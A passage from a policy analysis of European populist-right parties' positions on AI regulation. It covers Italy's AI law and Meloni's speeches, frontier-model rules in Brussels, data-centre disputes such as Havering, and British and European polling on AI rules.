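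The coalition also gave up its boldest attempt at digital sovereignty. The bill the Senate approved in March 2025 would have required public bodies to run their AI systems on servers in Italy. The Chamber of Deputies removed that requirement in June, and the Senate accepted the Chamber's changes. *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes those changes as easing the bill. Public buyers may still prefer suppliers that keep strategic data in Italian data centres, but they do not have to. RN and the AfD both campaign for the state to buy from domestic suppliers, whereas FdI dropped a rule of that kind from its own bill.

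### The decrees still to come

The part of the law that could matter most for AI safety gives the government twelve months to create criminal offences for failing to take safety measures when producing, selling or professionally using an AI system. The offences would apply only where the failure put lives, public safety or national security in real danger, and could cover negligence as well as intent.

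An offence like that could in principle apply to the developer of a frontier model, whose executives would then have to worry about prosecution in Italy as well as EU fines. But ministers would have to reconcile it with the promise that the law creates no new duties. The simplest way would be to punish only breaches of the AI Act, which would add a penalty without extending the rules.

The twelve months ended on 10 October 2026. Some AI decrees had appeared by June, when InsideOver's *Dati biometrici per la polizia e Palantir italiane* described a new coordinating committee and police use of biometric data. It is unclear whether the government has created the safety offence.

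### Meloni on work and human dignity

Meloni took up AI safety before most European leaders. In November 2023 she was the only head of an EU government to attend the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in England. As Italy prepared to chair the G7 in 2024, she warned of dramatic job losses, sharper rivalry between states and damage to democracy, according to Decode39's *Meloni vows to address AI ethics as Italy takes G-7 lead*. In a message to the next safety summit, in Seoul, she said she wanted governments and companies to keep AI under human control, Agenzia Vista (2024) reported.

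The Vatican has been Meloni's most visible partner on AI. She invited Pope Francis to the June 2024 summit in Puglia, where he became the first pope to attend a G7 summit, and told him that his words were an inspiration to the leaders (ANSA, 2024). Francis had asked them to ban lethal autonomous weapons, but they did not. In May 2025 she promised his successor, Leo XIV, that Italy would keep working with the Holy See on "human-centred" AI, according to Decode39's *Meloni pledges ethical AI alliance with Pope Leo XIV*.

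Leo has since made AI one of the main subjects of his papacy. He signed an encyclical on it, *Magnifica Humanitas*, on 15 May 2026. That was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, the encyclical that set out the Church's teaching on industrial labour (Holy See Press Office, *Presentazione della Lettera Enciclica “Magnifica Humanitas” del Santo Padre Leone XIV*, 2026).

Seven weeks later Meloni used similar ideas in a speech to the congress of UIL, one of Italy's three big trade union confederations. She said work was a source of dignity and identity as well as income. According to Radiocor's *AI*, she said there was a "very real" risk that millions of people would be pushed out of the labour market while wealth became ever more concentrated. 9colonne's *When machines replace the mind* reports that, in an earlier message to a conference on AI and work, she warned of obsolete workers and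 a shrinking middle class because machines were now replacing the human intellect.

The UIL speech is also the closest Meloni has come to discussing AI safety. She explained that AI agents keep working towards a goal after the user has stopped giving instructions, and that they involve other agents. She said they are bound only by the limits someone has specified. If an agent then causes harm, she said, nobody can say today whether the user, the platform or the programmer is at fault. She said she had put the question to the heads of the main AI companies and to other G7 leaders.

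This fairly describes a problem that worries safety researchers, which is that a system may pursue a goal in ways its user never thought to rule out. But Meloni was interested in who pays afterwards, and she did not call for testing the agents before release. She also had more power to act than she suggested, since Law 132 had already authorised her government to write rules on civil liability for AI, including who has to prove what in court.

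Meloni's speech to the G7 at Evian in June 2026 made some of the same points. Spadaro's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette in guardia* (2026) reports that *La Stampa* published the speech in September. She called for global standards to protect work, privacy and "human sovereignty", according to Euronews' *Meloni su intelligenza artificiale* (2026).

A newspaper close to her party made the speech sound more combative. Secolo d'Italia's *Intelligenza artificiale, Meloni mette al muro le big tech* (2026) describes her as putting the technology companies up against the wall, and quotes her as saying that the market cannot decide what is true. The editor evidently thought FdI's readers would enjoy an attack on Big Tech.

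Meloni was gentler on 12 October, when she told Assolombarda, the business association of the Milan area, that rules for AI were urgent but had to be global. She also described an "Italian way" to AI, which would grow out of manufacturing and work with people rather than replace them, according to Zazoom's *Meloni* (2026).

Insisting on global rules is reasonable when most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and Jonathan Reynolds makes a similar argument in London. It is also convenient for a government that would rather not impose rules itself. At Evian, the G7 leaders pledged closer coordination on the risks and opportunities of frontier AI (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). A more specific Italian proposal, such as a common rule on liability for AI agents, would show that Meloni wants more than a pledge.

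### Italy's line in Brussels

Italy's most important act on frontier models came before all but the earliest of these speeches. In the autumn of 2023 Adolfo Urso, the industry minister and a member of FdI, hosted his French and German counterparts in Rome to discuss AI. The three governments then jointly proposed codes of conduct that would have carried no sanctions at first. They mostly lost that argument, and in February 2024 all 27 governments endorsed a compromise that kept the duties binding.

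Meloni spoke at Bletchley Park about the dangers of AI in the same month that her government tried to weaken Europe's main rules on those dangers. She could answer that a voluntary code is still a safeguard, and that nobody knew in 2023 which rules would work. The other two governments in the group were centrist, and Italy's position was the ordinary view of a large European country that hoped to have an AI industry.

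Italy's position in the governments' negotiations on the digital omnibus is not established. Most of FdI's MEPs did not support the final text. If Italian ministers then accepted it on 29 June, the party was less demanding in government than in opposition to the centrist majority in the European Parliament.

### A centre-right record with a tech-sceptic vocabulary

Almost all the evidence for placing FdI on the tech-sceptic path comes from Meloni's public statements. She has talked about concentrated wealth and discarded workers for three years, to audiences ranging from trade unionists to G7 leaders, too consistently for this to be one speechwriter's passing idea.

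But Meloni's government has mostly avoided restricting AI developers. It tried to make the duties on frontier developers voluntary, dropped the server requirement, gave money to AI firms and added no duties for developers. The limits it did pass apply to employers, professionals and people who make deepfakes. A Christian Democratic government could have passed almost all of Law 132, and might have used the same language about human dignity.

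The party's economic views fit that reading. Varriale quotes Meloni as saying that the state does not create jobs, but adds that she has defended the government's special powers to intervene in strategic sectors. A leader with those views will probably want AI companies to invest in Italy and will object mainly when a foreign one buys something important. Her ties with Washington give her another reason to avoid a fight with American developers.

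FdI is following a conventional centre-right line for now. Meloni's speeches still make a deregulatory campaign less likely, because her opponents could quote them back at her. If large numbers of Italians started losing their jobs to AI, she could move to the tech-sceptic path without changing her rhetoric.

### Finland and Hungary

The Finns Party joined Finland's government in June 2023. That government proposed a law on national supervision of the AI Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, before many other EU countries had finished theirs. Five months later, the AfD voted against a German law with the same purpose. Unlike the Finns Party, the AfD was in opposition, but the two parties also differ in many other ways, and the Finns Party is more moderate.

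Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party, also passed a law in the autumn of 2025 to apply the AI Act and set up the supervision it requires. In March of that year, Fidesz had used its two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament to allow a ban on Pride marches and to let the police use facial recognition to identify people who attended them. Civil liberties groups argued that this use of facial recognition broke the Act's restrictions.

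### Poland and the Czech Republic

Law and Justice governed Poland from 2015 until December 2023. ANO, Andrej Babiš's party, led the Czech government from 2017 to 2021 and returned to office in December 2025. It began as a party of businessmen and anti-corruption voters, and fits the populist-right label less well than the others.

The Czech and Polish governments both wrote national AI strategies, in May 2019 and December 2020 respectively, with plans for research, skills and investment. In October 2020 both also joined 12 other EU countries, including France, Spain and Sweden, in signing a Danish-led paper. They asked the Commission to treat only a few uses of AI as high-risk and to rely more on voluntary measures. The signatories ranged from Spain's left-wing government to Poland's right-wing one, so signing the paper did not distinguish either the Czech or the Polish governing party from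 the others.

Law and Justice has been more active since it lost power. One of its MEPs, Piotr Müller, led the ECR's campaign for a deeper cut to the AI Act in 2026. Babiš's new government has had a vote in the Council throughout the omnibus negotiations, but how it used that vote is unclear.

### Sweden and the Netherlands

The Sweden Democrats had no ministers, but they had influence because Ulf Kristersson's centre-right government depended on them after the 2022 election. The party's own clearest act was to vote for the final omnibus in June 2026, which put it closer to the Swedish centre-right than to its European allies.

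Geert Wilders' Party for Freedom (PVV) was in the Dutch government for only 11 months, but one of its members, Zsolt Szabó, was junior minister for digital affairs. In April 2025 he presented a policy that let public bodies use generative AI under certain conditions. The policy was routine work for a digital ministry and set no rules for companies. The PVV brought down the government six weeks later in a dispute over asylum.

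### Does office moderate these parties?

None of these parties campaigned against AI safety rules while in government. Varriale gives Meloni as an example of a wider pattern of far-right parties moderating their positions once in power. There are plausible reasons this would apply to AI. A government that refuses to apply an EU law risks being taken to court and fined. Civil servants draft its bills, coalition partners can object to them, and ministers meet the heads of AI companies and hear from their own security services what the models can do.

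The alternative explanation is that these parties had nothing to moderate. ANO's first government left office almost a year before ChatGPT was released. Law and Justice lost power in the same month that negotiators agreed on the AI Act. The PVV was preoccupied with asylum. None of them faced voters who cared about frontier models or a domestic opponent closely identified with the subject, as Andy Burnham is in Britain, so they had no political incentive to take a more extreme position.

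A fairer test is how the parties behaved in office on subjects their voters did care about, and there the record is uneven. Meloni has cooperated with the EU far more than she once promised, and she has admitted hundreds of thousands of foreign workers. But she also built detention centres for migrants in Albania and fought the courts over them. Fidesz became more radical during its long time in office, and the facial recognition law was part of that change.

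Holding office seems to limit what these parties do where EU law binds them and the public has little interest in the subject. Those limits would probably keep a new populist-right government from ignoring the AI Act in its first year, and a President Le Pen would find it harder to exempt French companies from the Act than to promise to do so. These parties' record in office is much weaker evidence of what such a government would do once AI could decide elections. If Reform won in Britain, it would not be constrained by EU law.

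### FdI and the other parties in the position grid

FdI's entry for frontier models was 0 based on European Parliament votes alone. It changes to "against, 2" because the 2023 joint proposal was an official text specifically about those models. Meloni's later remarks on AI agents suggest support for limits but would score only 1. If her government creates the safety offence and applies it to developers, the entry should change to "for limits, 3".

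The entry for work depends on the rules for doctors and judges, which reserve decisions for people rather than whole jobs.

| Question | FdI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for frontier models | Against, 2 | Proposal with France and Germany for codes of conduct (November 2023) |
| General AI regulation | Mixed, 3 | National AI law in 2025, attempts to loosen the AI Act in 2026 |
| Big Tech and speech law | Silent, 0 | No known official position; the deepfake offence punishes individuals, not platforms |
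| Data centres | Silent, 0 | Law 132 favours data centres in Italy but does not deal with local objections |
| AI and work | For limits, 3 | Law 132 reserves medical and judicial decisions for people |

For the other parties, all the evidence scored 2 or 3 concerns general AI regulation. The PVV has no row because Szabó's policy provides no answer to any of the five questions. The Finns Party and Fidesz get credit in their entries for laws that the EU required them to pass.

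| Party | General AI regulation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Finns Party (Finland) | For limits, 3 | Law on supervision of the AI Act, in force since January 2026 |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | Mixed, 3 | Law applying the AI Act (2025), facial recognition at banned marches (2025) |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | Mixed, 3 | Vote for the AI Act in 2024, Müller's campaign to loosen it in 2026 |
| Sweden Democrats | Against, 3 | Vote for the final omnibus (June 2026) |
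| ANO (Czech Republic) | Against, 2 | Joint paper for fewer high-risk rules (October 2020) |

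## Data centres: national ambitions and local opposition

A data centre is a warehouse full of computers, and the AI industry needs more and larger ones every year. They bring the populist right's deregulatory and tech-sceptic paths into conflict. A party's leader wants the investment, and can cite AI's demand for electricity to argue for gas or nuclear power. People who live near the site object to noise, water use, lost farmland and the prospect of higher bills, and they complain to councillors who may belong to the same party. Both the leader and the councillors can claim to defend ordinary people, but the leader blames climate ministers while the councillors blame developers and foreign technology companies.

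### The AfD's small reactors

Cheap energy is central to the AfD's AI programme, and in April 2026 the party proposed a way to supply it. Balten, Holm and colleagues (2026), in *Kleine modulare Reaktoren ermöglichen* ("Making small modular reactors possible"), argued that data centres need power around the clock, which wind and sun cannot guarantee. Their priority is to restart the three nuclear plants that Germany closed in 2023. They also want small modular reactors (SMRs), which factories would produce in standard units of 5 to 300 megawatts (MW). The motion asks the government to:

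- write licensing rules for SMRs;
- promote pilot projects that supply both power and heat;
- fund research to support at least two pilots, each linking a large data centre to a town's heating network;
- make that link a condition of start-up subsidies;
- publish a strategy for fuel and nuclear waste, including storage costs;
- work with other countries on common safety standards and licensing.

The timetable is doubtful. The motion says SMRs could close the supply gap quickly, but its explanatory notes acknowledge that they are not yet available on an industrial scale. The government had already told the party in August 2025 that using them would break German law and that there was no reliable date for building any. Its answer, Bundesregierung's *Zum aktuellen und künftigen Energiebedarf einer deutschen KI-Recheninfrastruktur* (2025), cites an estimate that Germany's data centres could use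 about 42 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2035. Supplying them all would take about 18 of the largest SMRs, since a 300 MW reactor running 90% of the time produces about 2.4 TWh a year. The three closed plants produced a little over 30 TWh in 2022, but their owners have begun dismantling them.

The AfD's motion calls for small modular reactors right beside data centres, with both close enough to towns to heat them. It presents the heat as a benefit to the towns, but a reactor next door is unlikely to reassure residents who already object to a data centre. The motion also calls for international safety standards for the reactors, but the party is not known to have asked for such standards for the AI models they would power.

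### AI as an argument against net zero

Reform makes a similar argument against Britain's net zero target. In August 2025 Richard Tice, the party's deputy leader, claimed that "Net Stupid Zero means we cannot benefit from AI data centers". *AI vs. Net Zero*, an article by Takver for the climate news site DeSmog, reports that Zia Yusuf has also called for fossil fuels to power British AI. So has the Conservative Claire Coutinho, who said that the biggest obstacle to the AI revolution would be the "fanatical approach" to emissions taken by Ed Miliband, then Labour's energy secretary.

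Tice is right that electricity is a problem. *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), cites a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. It is less clear that net zero is to blame. Gas plants often set the wholesale price of British electricity, so burning more gas would not necessarily make it cheap. Developers also wait years for a grid connection, and abolishing the net zero target would not by itself shorten the queue. Jenny Martos of Global Energy Monitor, which tracks fossil fuel projects, told DeSmog that new gas plants could become stranded assets if AI needs less power than forecasters expect.

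Labour has since weakened the argument by allowing some gas. A policy published in October 2026 lets data centres that the government considers "exceptionally strategic" generate their own power, for example with gas turbines, while they wait for a grid connection.

Tice's argument does not depend on a view about AI. He opposed net zero before the data centre boom and would presumably still oppose it if the boom ended.

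### The British government's plan

Britain has about 2 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity, and the government thinks it will need around 6 GW by 2030. Clark and colleagues describe several measures to increase capacity. Five "AI Growth Zones" offer faster grid connections and lower energy bills. English councils must give substantial weight to the national need for data centres when deciding planning applications. Developers of the largest projects can also ask for a minister to decide instead of the council. The government announced plans for that route in December 2024 and took a further step towards opening it in October 2025, according to its *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025).

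The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), published on 28 October, would guide those ministerial decisions in England and is open for comment until 8 January 2027. The government has said that the criteria will include grid connections, water use, environmental damage and local benefits, and that ministers may refuse a project if developers cannot manage serious harm. A cross-party committee of MPs began scrutinising the draft on 4 December, according to UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026).

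The ministerial route could take most of the important decisions away from councils. Alexander (2026) mapped the industry in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom* and found that most new capacity will bypass local planning. She also found that much of the existing capacity is unused, which casts doubt on the urgency of building more.

Ministers have refused to pause construction. The Greens called for a halt to new approvals in late August (Barber, 2026, *Greens call for pause on new data centre approvals*). When a Labour MP called for a moratorium on 9 September, Andy Burnham replied that he "won't go as far as a moratorium" and that data centres could be a "magnet" for investment (James, 2026, *Burnham rejects call from Labour MP for moratorium on data centres*). On 17 September the government rejected a petition for a moratorium outside the AI Growth Zones. Cottle-Hunkin's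 petition, *Introduce urgent moratorium on AI Data Centres and BESS*, also covers large batteries and has more than 32,000 signatures.

The government's alternative to a pause is for developers to invest in the places that host data centres. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests, on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and national security. The tests are voluntary, but "strategic" data centres must meet them to get extra help, such as a faster grid connection. Their developers must also agree a Local Benefit Plan with the community, which might pay for parks, transport or a town centre. John Healey, the chancellor, said he was ready to back data centres that provide such benefits and help build public trust (Jarvis, *John Healey says "we have to develop more data centres"*, 2026).

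The payments matter because data centres create few permanent jobs. A £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 full-time jobs on site, or one for every £25 million of investment. Data centres would create only a quarter of the jobs that the industry body techUK projects, according to a Verdant report covered in *Burnham won’t pause UK data centres as jobs claims disputed* (Stan, 2026).

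Dan Tomlinson, the growth minister, hopes that local investment and "community consent" will spare Britain the "polarizing debate" he sees in the United States. International Business Times' *UK Minister Backs Data Center Expansion Despite Growing International Backlash* (2026) reports that voters in at least 38 American jurisdictions backed restrictions on data centres in November. The covenant promises residents a say over how developers spend the money for local investment, but a minister can still approve a large project without residents' agreement.

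### Reform and the Havering data centre

Reform's local representatives have opposed at least one very large data centre, planned near North Ockendon, a village in the London borough of Havering. The site is on green belt land, where planning rules normally prevent building. In November 2022 the council's cabinet agreed to keep developing the plan with the company Digital Reef. Havering Council's *Cabinet endorse East Havering £5.3bn datacentre opportunity* described plans for Europe's largest data centre, on 499 acres, with an estimated 2,370 permanent jobs. Its planned capacity of 600 MW is almost a third of Britain's current data centre capacity.

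Opposition began at once, and Reform did not lead it. The countryside charity CPRE said it was "appalled", and the leader of the council's Conservative group called for a public inquiry, according to DatacenterDynamics' *600MW East London green belt data center faces opposition*. In 2024 Ian Pirie of Havering Friends of the Earth told the local radio station Time 107.5 that construction would take 10 to 12 years and fill quiet country lanes with lorries. He also feared approval would set a precedent for more building on the green belt.

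Lepone (2025) reported in *Data centre development project sparks local strife* that by June 2025 local Reform representatives were opposing the plan alongside residents. By then the council was forecasting 9,000 jobs and £13.5 million a year for the borough. It is unclear why the jobs forecast had almost quadrupled, though the new figure may include construction work.

Havering wants to approve the scheme through a local development order, which grants planning permission in advance for a particular kind of building on a particular site. In March 2026 the planning committee considered only whether officers could begin consulting the public, according to Havering Council. According to a summary by Open Council Network, an assessment had found no other available and potentially suitable site for a campus of this size, but the harm to the green belt carried significant weight. ELF's *Green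 Belt at Risk* (2026) describes how an environmental law charity is helping a residents' group that opposes the scheme.

The project still seems to be alive. TechRadar's *'This is rural. This is country. Leave it as it is'* reported in November 2026 on local anger at a planned 600 MW data centre in London's green belt, presumably this one. There is no known vote by Reform councillors on the scheme. The council would have to adopt the order by formal resolution, and Reform councillors' votes on that resolution would be better evidence than the party's objections so far.

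### Other parties' local opposition

Most of the organised opposition in Britain has come from other parties. Cheryl Cottle-Hunkin, who started the petition, is a Liberal Democrat councillor in Devon. Data Centre Review's *Petition calls for moratorium on data centres, BESS outside AI Growth Zones* also reports that the Scottish National Party's National Council backed a temporary moratorium in July 2026, which the Scottish government had not adopted. The Scottish Greens' *17,300 object to world’s largest data centre in Dumfries and Galloway* (2026) gives the largest count of objections. In Essex, Loughton Town Council objected when the developer Nscale enlarged its plans, according to Data Centre Review's *Nscale latest to face public backlash over proposed data centre*.

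| Site | Planned size | Opposition | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havering, London | 600 MW | Residents, CPRE, the Conservative group leader, Reform representatives | Council preparing a planning order |
| Alverdiscott, Devon | Up to 1.5 GW | Residents, over scale and farmland | Proposed |
| Cato, Fife | 600 MW | More than 1,200 objections | Proposed |
| Chapelcross, Dumfries and Galloway | "World's largest" | Scottish Greens, 17,300 objections | Before the council in November 2026 |
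| Loughton, Essex | 50% more internal capacity than first planned | Town council, over the grid and cooling | Outline approval in 2024, changes in dispute |

It is unclear whether local politicians from the AfD, RN or Fratelli d'Italia have opposed particular data centres. In the Netherlands, an independent local party helped to defeat one of Europe's best-known projects, a huge Meta campus in Zeewolde. The council approved the campus in December 2021, the party opposing it came first in the municipal election three months later, and Meta then dropped the plan. A populist-right party could win votes in the same way, but it would often have to compete with independents, Greens or liberals who had taken up the cause first.

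### What a hostile council can block

Reform has been much more aggressive towards solar farms and batteries. After it won control of ten English councils in May 2025, Tice promised to use "every lever" against renewable energy projects there. Lempriere and Gabbatiss (2025), in *Reform-led councils threaten 6GW of solar and battery schemes across England*, found nearly 5.9 GW of solar and battery capacity awaiting local permission in those areas. The figure does not show how much of that capacity Reform later blocked.

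The party had less power than Tice implied. Most of the ten are county councils, and in those areas the district councils decide ordinary planning applications. A county council can object, campaign, or write planning policies that the district must consider. If the district refuses permission, the developer can appeal, and about 80% of solar appeals over the previous five years succeeded. But an appeal can delay a project by up to a year, which may be long enough for it to lose its grid connection. Gareth Phillips, a planning lawyer, expected Reform's councils to cause a "nuisance" with "limited effect".

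A council could delay a data centre in the same way, but Reform's councillors have less reason to try. Fighting solar farms is national party policy, whereas opposing a data centre puts them at odds with Farage and Tice. They may also want the income a data centre would bring. Developers can ask a minister to approve the largest data centres, so a council's refusal would matter most for smaller ones.

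Residents may not care about the distinction, since a field of batteries and a data centre can take up the same farmland. Reform has promised to ban battery storage, so its councillors could support half of Cottle-Hunkin's petition without departing from party policy. While the party is in opposition, its leaders in London can probably keep praising investment while its councillors oppose particular sites, despite the contradiction. In government, Reform ministers would have to decide the largest applications, including some in areas run by their own councillors.

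### Why opposition to a building is weak evidence about AI safety

Most of the objections in Havering would apply to any very large warehouse, and just as strongly to a data centre that stored bank records. Blocking the site would not change how a developer tests its models, because the developer could train them somewhere else.

Support for data centres is equally poor evidence of hostility to safety rules. Burnham wants many more data centres and also wants international guardrails on AI, while the Greens want a pause on construction and worldwide oversight of AI.

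People worried about frontier models have a reason to want data centres in their own country. The Treasury argues that British data centres would give the country a say in how AI develops. A government can also inspect or switch off computers on its own territory, but not abroad. A vote on Alex Sobel's emergency shutdown amendment, unlike a planning decision, would be evidence of politicians' views on AI safety, because the amendment concerns what the state may do when an AI system becomes dangerous.

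Local disputes could still push a party towards tech-scepticism. A councillor who has spent years fighting an American company's data centre has a grievance and an audience, and might start to attack the company's products too. No Reform politician is known to have done this.

The Havering case changes Reform's entry in the position grid from "against, 1" to "mixed, 1". Reform's national figures want more data centres, but its local representatives opposed one in Havering, and both kinds of evidence score 1. The new entry is based on the Havering objections of June 2025, Tice's remark in August 2025 and Farage's in early 2026. The AfD's entry stays at "against, 2".

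## What the parties' voters want

Most Reform voters probably want tighter control of AI companies than their party has proposed. The evidence for Germany, France and Italy is thinner, and mainly concerns whom voters trust to regulate AI rather than which rules they want.

### Support for rules in Britain

The most detailed British study is *UK Compass*, by the research groups Diffusion and CPS Insights. YouGov surveyed 2,911 adults for it between 27 November and 19 December 2025 (an effective sample of 2,774 after weighting). *UK Compass* found that 85% said Britain needs stronger laws to make AI safe and secure, while 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines.

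The study gives no separate figure for Reform voters on this question, but 23% of the sample supported Reform. Even if everyone who preferred voluntary guidelines had been a Reform voter, they would have made up less than half of the party's supporters. The real share is almost certainly much smaller.

Hardly anyone will object to laws that make something "safe and secure", so another survey question is more useful. People chose between trusting the leading AI companies to manage safety voluntarily and giving the government powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, and they preferred the government powers by 78% to 10%. That preference is close to what the position grid counts as support for limits on frontier models, although only 44% of people felt strongly about it.

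Support falls as the proposals become more drastic. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January 2025, in which 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, 82% mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI institute, 71% a licensing system and 60% a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such measures, which is a reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. In a September 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which Diffusion cites, 89% of 1,928 adults said safety should take priority over speed, even if this slowed development.

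None of these figures shows whether left and right disagree. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) tested that in *Artificial intelligence*, using a November 2024 survey by the research institute NatCen. The survey asked what would make people more comfortable with AI and let them choose any number of items from a list. Among the most left-wing third of respondents, 76% chose laws and regulations, compared with 70% of the most right-wing third. The respondents came from a probability-based panel, which is usually more representative than one that people volunteer to join (NatCen, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*).

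The gap in support for AI laws was wider between people with libertarian views (77%) and those with authoritarian views (67%), who are probably closer to Reform's voters. Income and digital skills predicted people's answers better than politics did. By the definition used here, AI regulation was barely a partisan issue among British voters.

Politics made more difference to how people felt about particular uses of AI. On a scale from −3 to +3, where a positive score means the benefits outweigh the concerns, authoritarians gave police facial recognition 1.6 and libertarians gave it 0.7. Authoritarians were also mildly positive about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare, which libertarians disliked. Farage's and the AfD's tolerance of state surveillance therefore seems to match authoritarian voters' views. However, authoritarians disliked driverless cars more than libertarians did.

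### Reining in the billionaires

Diffusion argues that only one of the framings of AI regulation it tested, reining in the power of tech billionaires, appealed to both Green and Reform voters. The survey asked people whether they would rather "rein in the unchecked power of billionaires" or support business and engineers to drive growth. Reform voters chose the first by 55% to 34% and Green voters by 90% to 6%. Conservatives were almost evenly split.

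This is the best direct evidence that Reform's voters might welcome a tech-sceptic party, but the question, as worded in the full report, does not mention AI or technology. Respondents could have chosen the first option while thinking about tax avoidance or newspaper owners. Diffusion's web summary, *UK AI Compass*, describes the same result as support for reining in "the US tech billionaires behind AI". It also puts support among Labour voters at 73%, compared with 62% in the full report, without explaining the difference.

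Majorities of both Green and Reform voters chose the anti-billionaire option, but Green voters were 35 points more likely to do so. If politicians made AI policy mainly about billionaires, they might divide voters along party lines on a subject where they largely agree. A demand simply for stronger laws would probably unite more people, though the study does not report the party figures needed to confirm this.

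A concrete proposal, a tax on work done by AI instead of humans, did worse with Reform's supporters. YouGov found that 47% of Britons supported the tax and 20% opposed it, while people who had voted Reform at the last election were split, with 34% in favour and 31% against.

| Position | Reform | Conservative | Labour | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rein in billionaires rather than support business (Diffusion) | 55% | 47% | 62% | 90% |
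| Very or extremely important for Britain to develop its own AI (Diffusion) | 53% | 56% | 65% | 37% |
| Tax work done by AI (YouGov) | 34% | 38% | 55–58% | 55–58% |

Diffusion grouped people by how they would vote now and YouGov by how they voted in 2024, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Still, some Reform voters who resent billionaires evidently do not want to tax those billionaires' machines.

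Elon Musk complicates this further. Diffusion found that 44% of Reform voters had a favourable view of him, compared with 3% of Green voters. A Reform politician who attacked "tech billionaires" would be attacking someone many of the party's voters like.

### Which arguments people liked

Respondents in the same study heard five recorded messages and moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each one as it played. The dial started at 50, and respondents rated each message again at the end.

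The message closest to AI safety policy proposed making the AI Security Institute independent, with legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems. Diffusion had sorted its respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI. All six became more favourable when the recording reached the proposal, and the gap between the most and least favourable groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. The group with the highest Reform vote, which the study calls Disengaged Traditionalists, finished at 72.1, compared with an average of 72.2 for the whole sample.

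A message about preventing "runaway risks" and keeping AI under human control did much worse. It had the weakest start of the five and the lowest final score, 66.1, though it recovered among some listeners once they had time to think. In the focus groups that followed in April 2026, some participants dismissed the idea of losing control, and one said you could "just turn it off". People who think that may still want a regulator with the power to turn AI off, so a politician can probably win support for the safety rules without first convincing voters of the most alarming reasons for them.

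The Disengaged Traditionalists gave their highest final score, 73.3, to a message about workers. It opened with patriotic language, followed by an accusation that global corporations want to replace British workers with AI and send the profits overseas, and a call for workers and unions to have a say. Apart from the role for unions, this is very close to the tech-sceptic path. One focus group participant, a political historian, warned that Reform would use the nationalist opening better than Labour could.

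A good score does not mean a message changed anyone's mind. Respondents heard no reply from an opponent, and the study included no follow-up survey weeks later to check whether the effect had lasted.

### Does distrust send worried voters to Reform?

Diffusion also makes the bolder claim that AI anxiety is "reshaping the electoral map". It says worried voters are leaving Labour, with distrust acting as a "switch" that sends those who still believe the state can act to the Greens and those who have given up on it to Reform.

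It supports this with figures for four regions.

| Region | No trust at all in the government on AI | Rise in Reform's support since the 2024 election |
|---|---|---|
| London | 34% | 7 points |
| Scotland | 51% | 21 points |
| North East | 62% | 14 points |
| East Midlands | 64% | 11 points |

London fits the theory, but among the other three regions, Reform gained less where distrust was higher. Four regions are too few to establish a pattern anyway.

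The study's six groups also fit poorly with the theory that distrust sends worried people to Reform. In the group the study calls Alarmed Populists, 97% were worried about AI and only 3% trusted the government to control it, but 28% intended to vote Green and 25% Reform. Among the Pragmatic Sceptics, a well-educated and worried group, just 10% trusted the government, and 40% intended to vote Green. Diffusion says this group still thinks the system can be repaired, which may be true, but it gives no survey figure for that belief.

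The association between worry, distrust and leaving Labour may have simpler explanations. Older people worry more about AI, and two-thirds of the Disengaged Traditionalists, the group that favours Reform most, are over 55. Less than a third of the group have ever used an AI tool. People who have turned against a government also tend to doubt its competence at everything, so distrust on AI may result from leaving Labour rather than cause it. A single survey cannot separate these possibilities, because it measures worry, trust and voting intention at the same time. The study also relied on people's memory of how they voted 17 months earlier.

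Reform's rise can be explained without AI. NatCen's *Who supports Reform?* (2026) considers whether the party's support is mainly a protest vote, and points to flat living standards, high inflation and long waits for hospital treatment. Frustration with institutions is also widespread, with almost two in five Britons saying they would rather "burn it all down" than improve them (More in Common, 2025).

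The study presents its strategic advice as interpretation and says that readers may draw different conclusions from the data. Much of the advice is for Labour and for campaigners who want stronger AI rules. It includes using the phrase "US tech billionaires" to mobilise voters and treating distrust of the state as what decides where worried people go politically. A loosely worded survey result supports the first suggestion, but the second depends on a causal claim that the survey cannot support.

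### Whom the AfD's and RN's supporters trust

The best comparable data for the rest of Europe come from *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a 25-country study by the Pew Research Center. Interviewers telephoned people in European countries between January and April 2025 and asked how much they trusted the EU to regulate the use of AI effectively. The table shows the share who had "some" or "a lot of" trust, among people with a favourable view of a populist-right party and among those with an unfavourable one.

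| Party | Favourable view of the party | Unfavourable view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (Germany) | 43% | 78% | 35 points |
| Sweden Democrats | 39% | 60% | 21 |
| Fidesz (Hungary) | 45% | 65% | 20 |
| Law and Justice (Poland) | 32% | 51% | 19 |
| Reform UK | 46% | 63% | 17 |
| RN (France) | 38% | 52% | 14 |
| PVV (Netherlands) | 60% | 72% | 12 |

Germany has by far the largest gap in trust in the EU between the populist right's supporters and other people. RN's supporters trust the EU slightly less than the AfD's do, but they stand out less because so many other French people distrust it too. If both parties attacked the Commission's AI Office, the AfD would set itself apart from the rest of the electorate much more than RN would.

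Fratelli d'Italia is missing from Pew's chart, which includes only statistically significant differences, so Meloni's supporters probably think much like other Italians on this question. Italians are unusually worried and unusually distrustful. Half were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 35% in France and 29% in Germany. Only 42% trusted the EU to regulate it, and 37% trusted Italy to do so. Meloni's warnings about lost jobs and human dignity suit that audience well.

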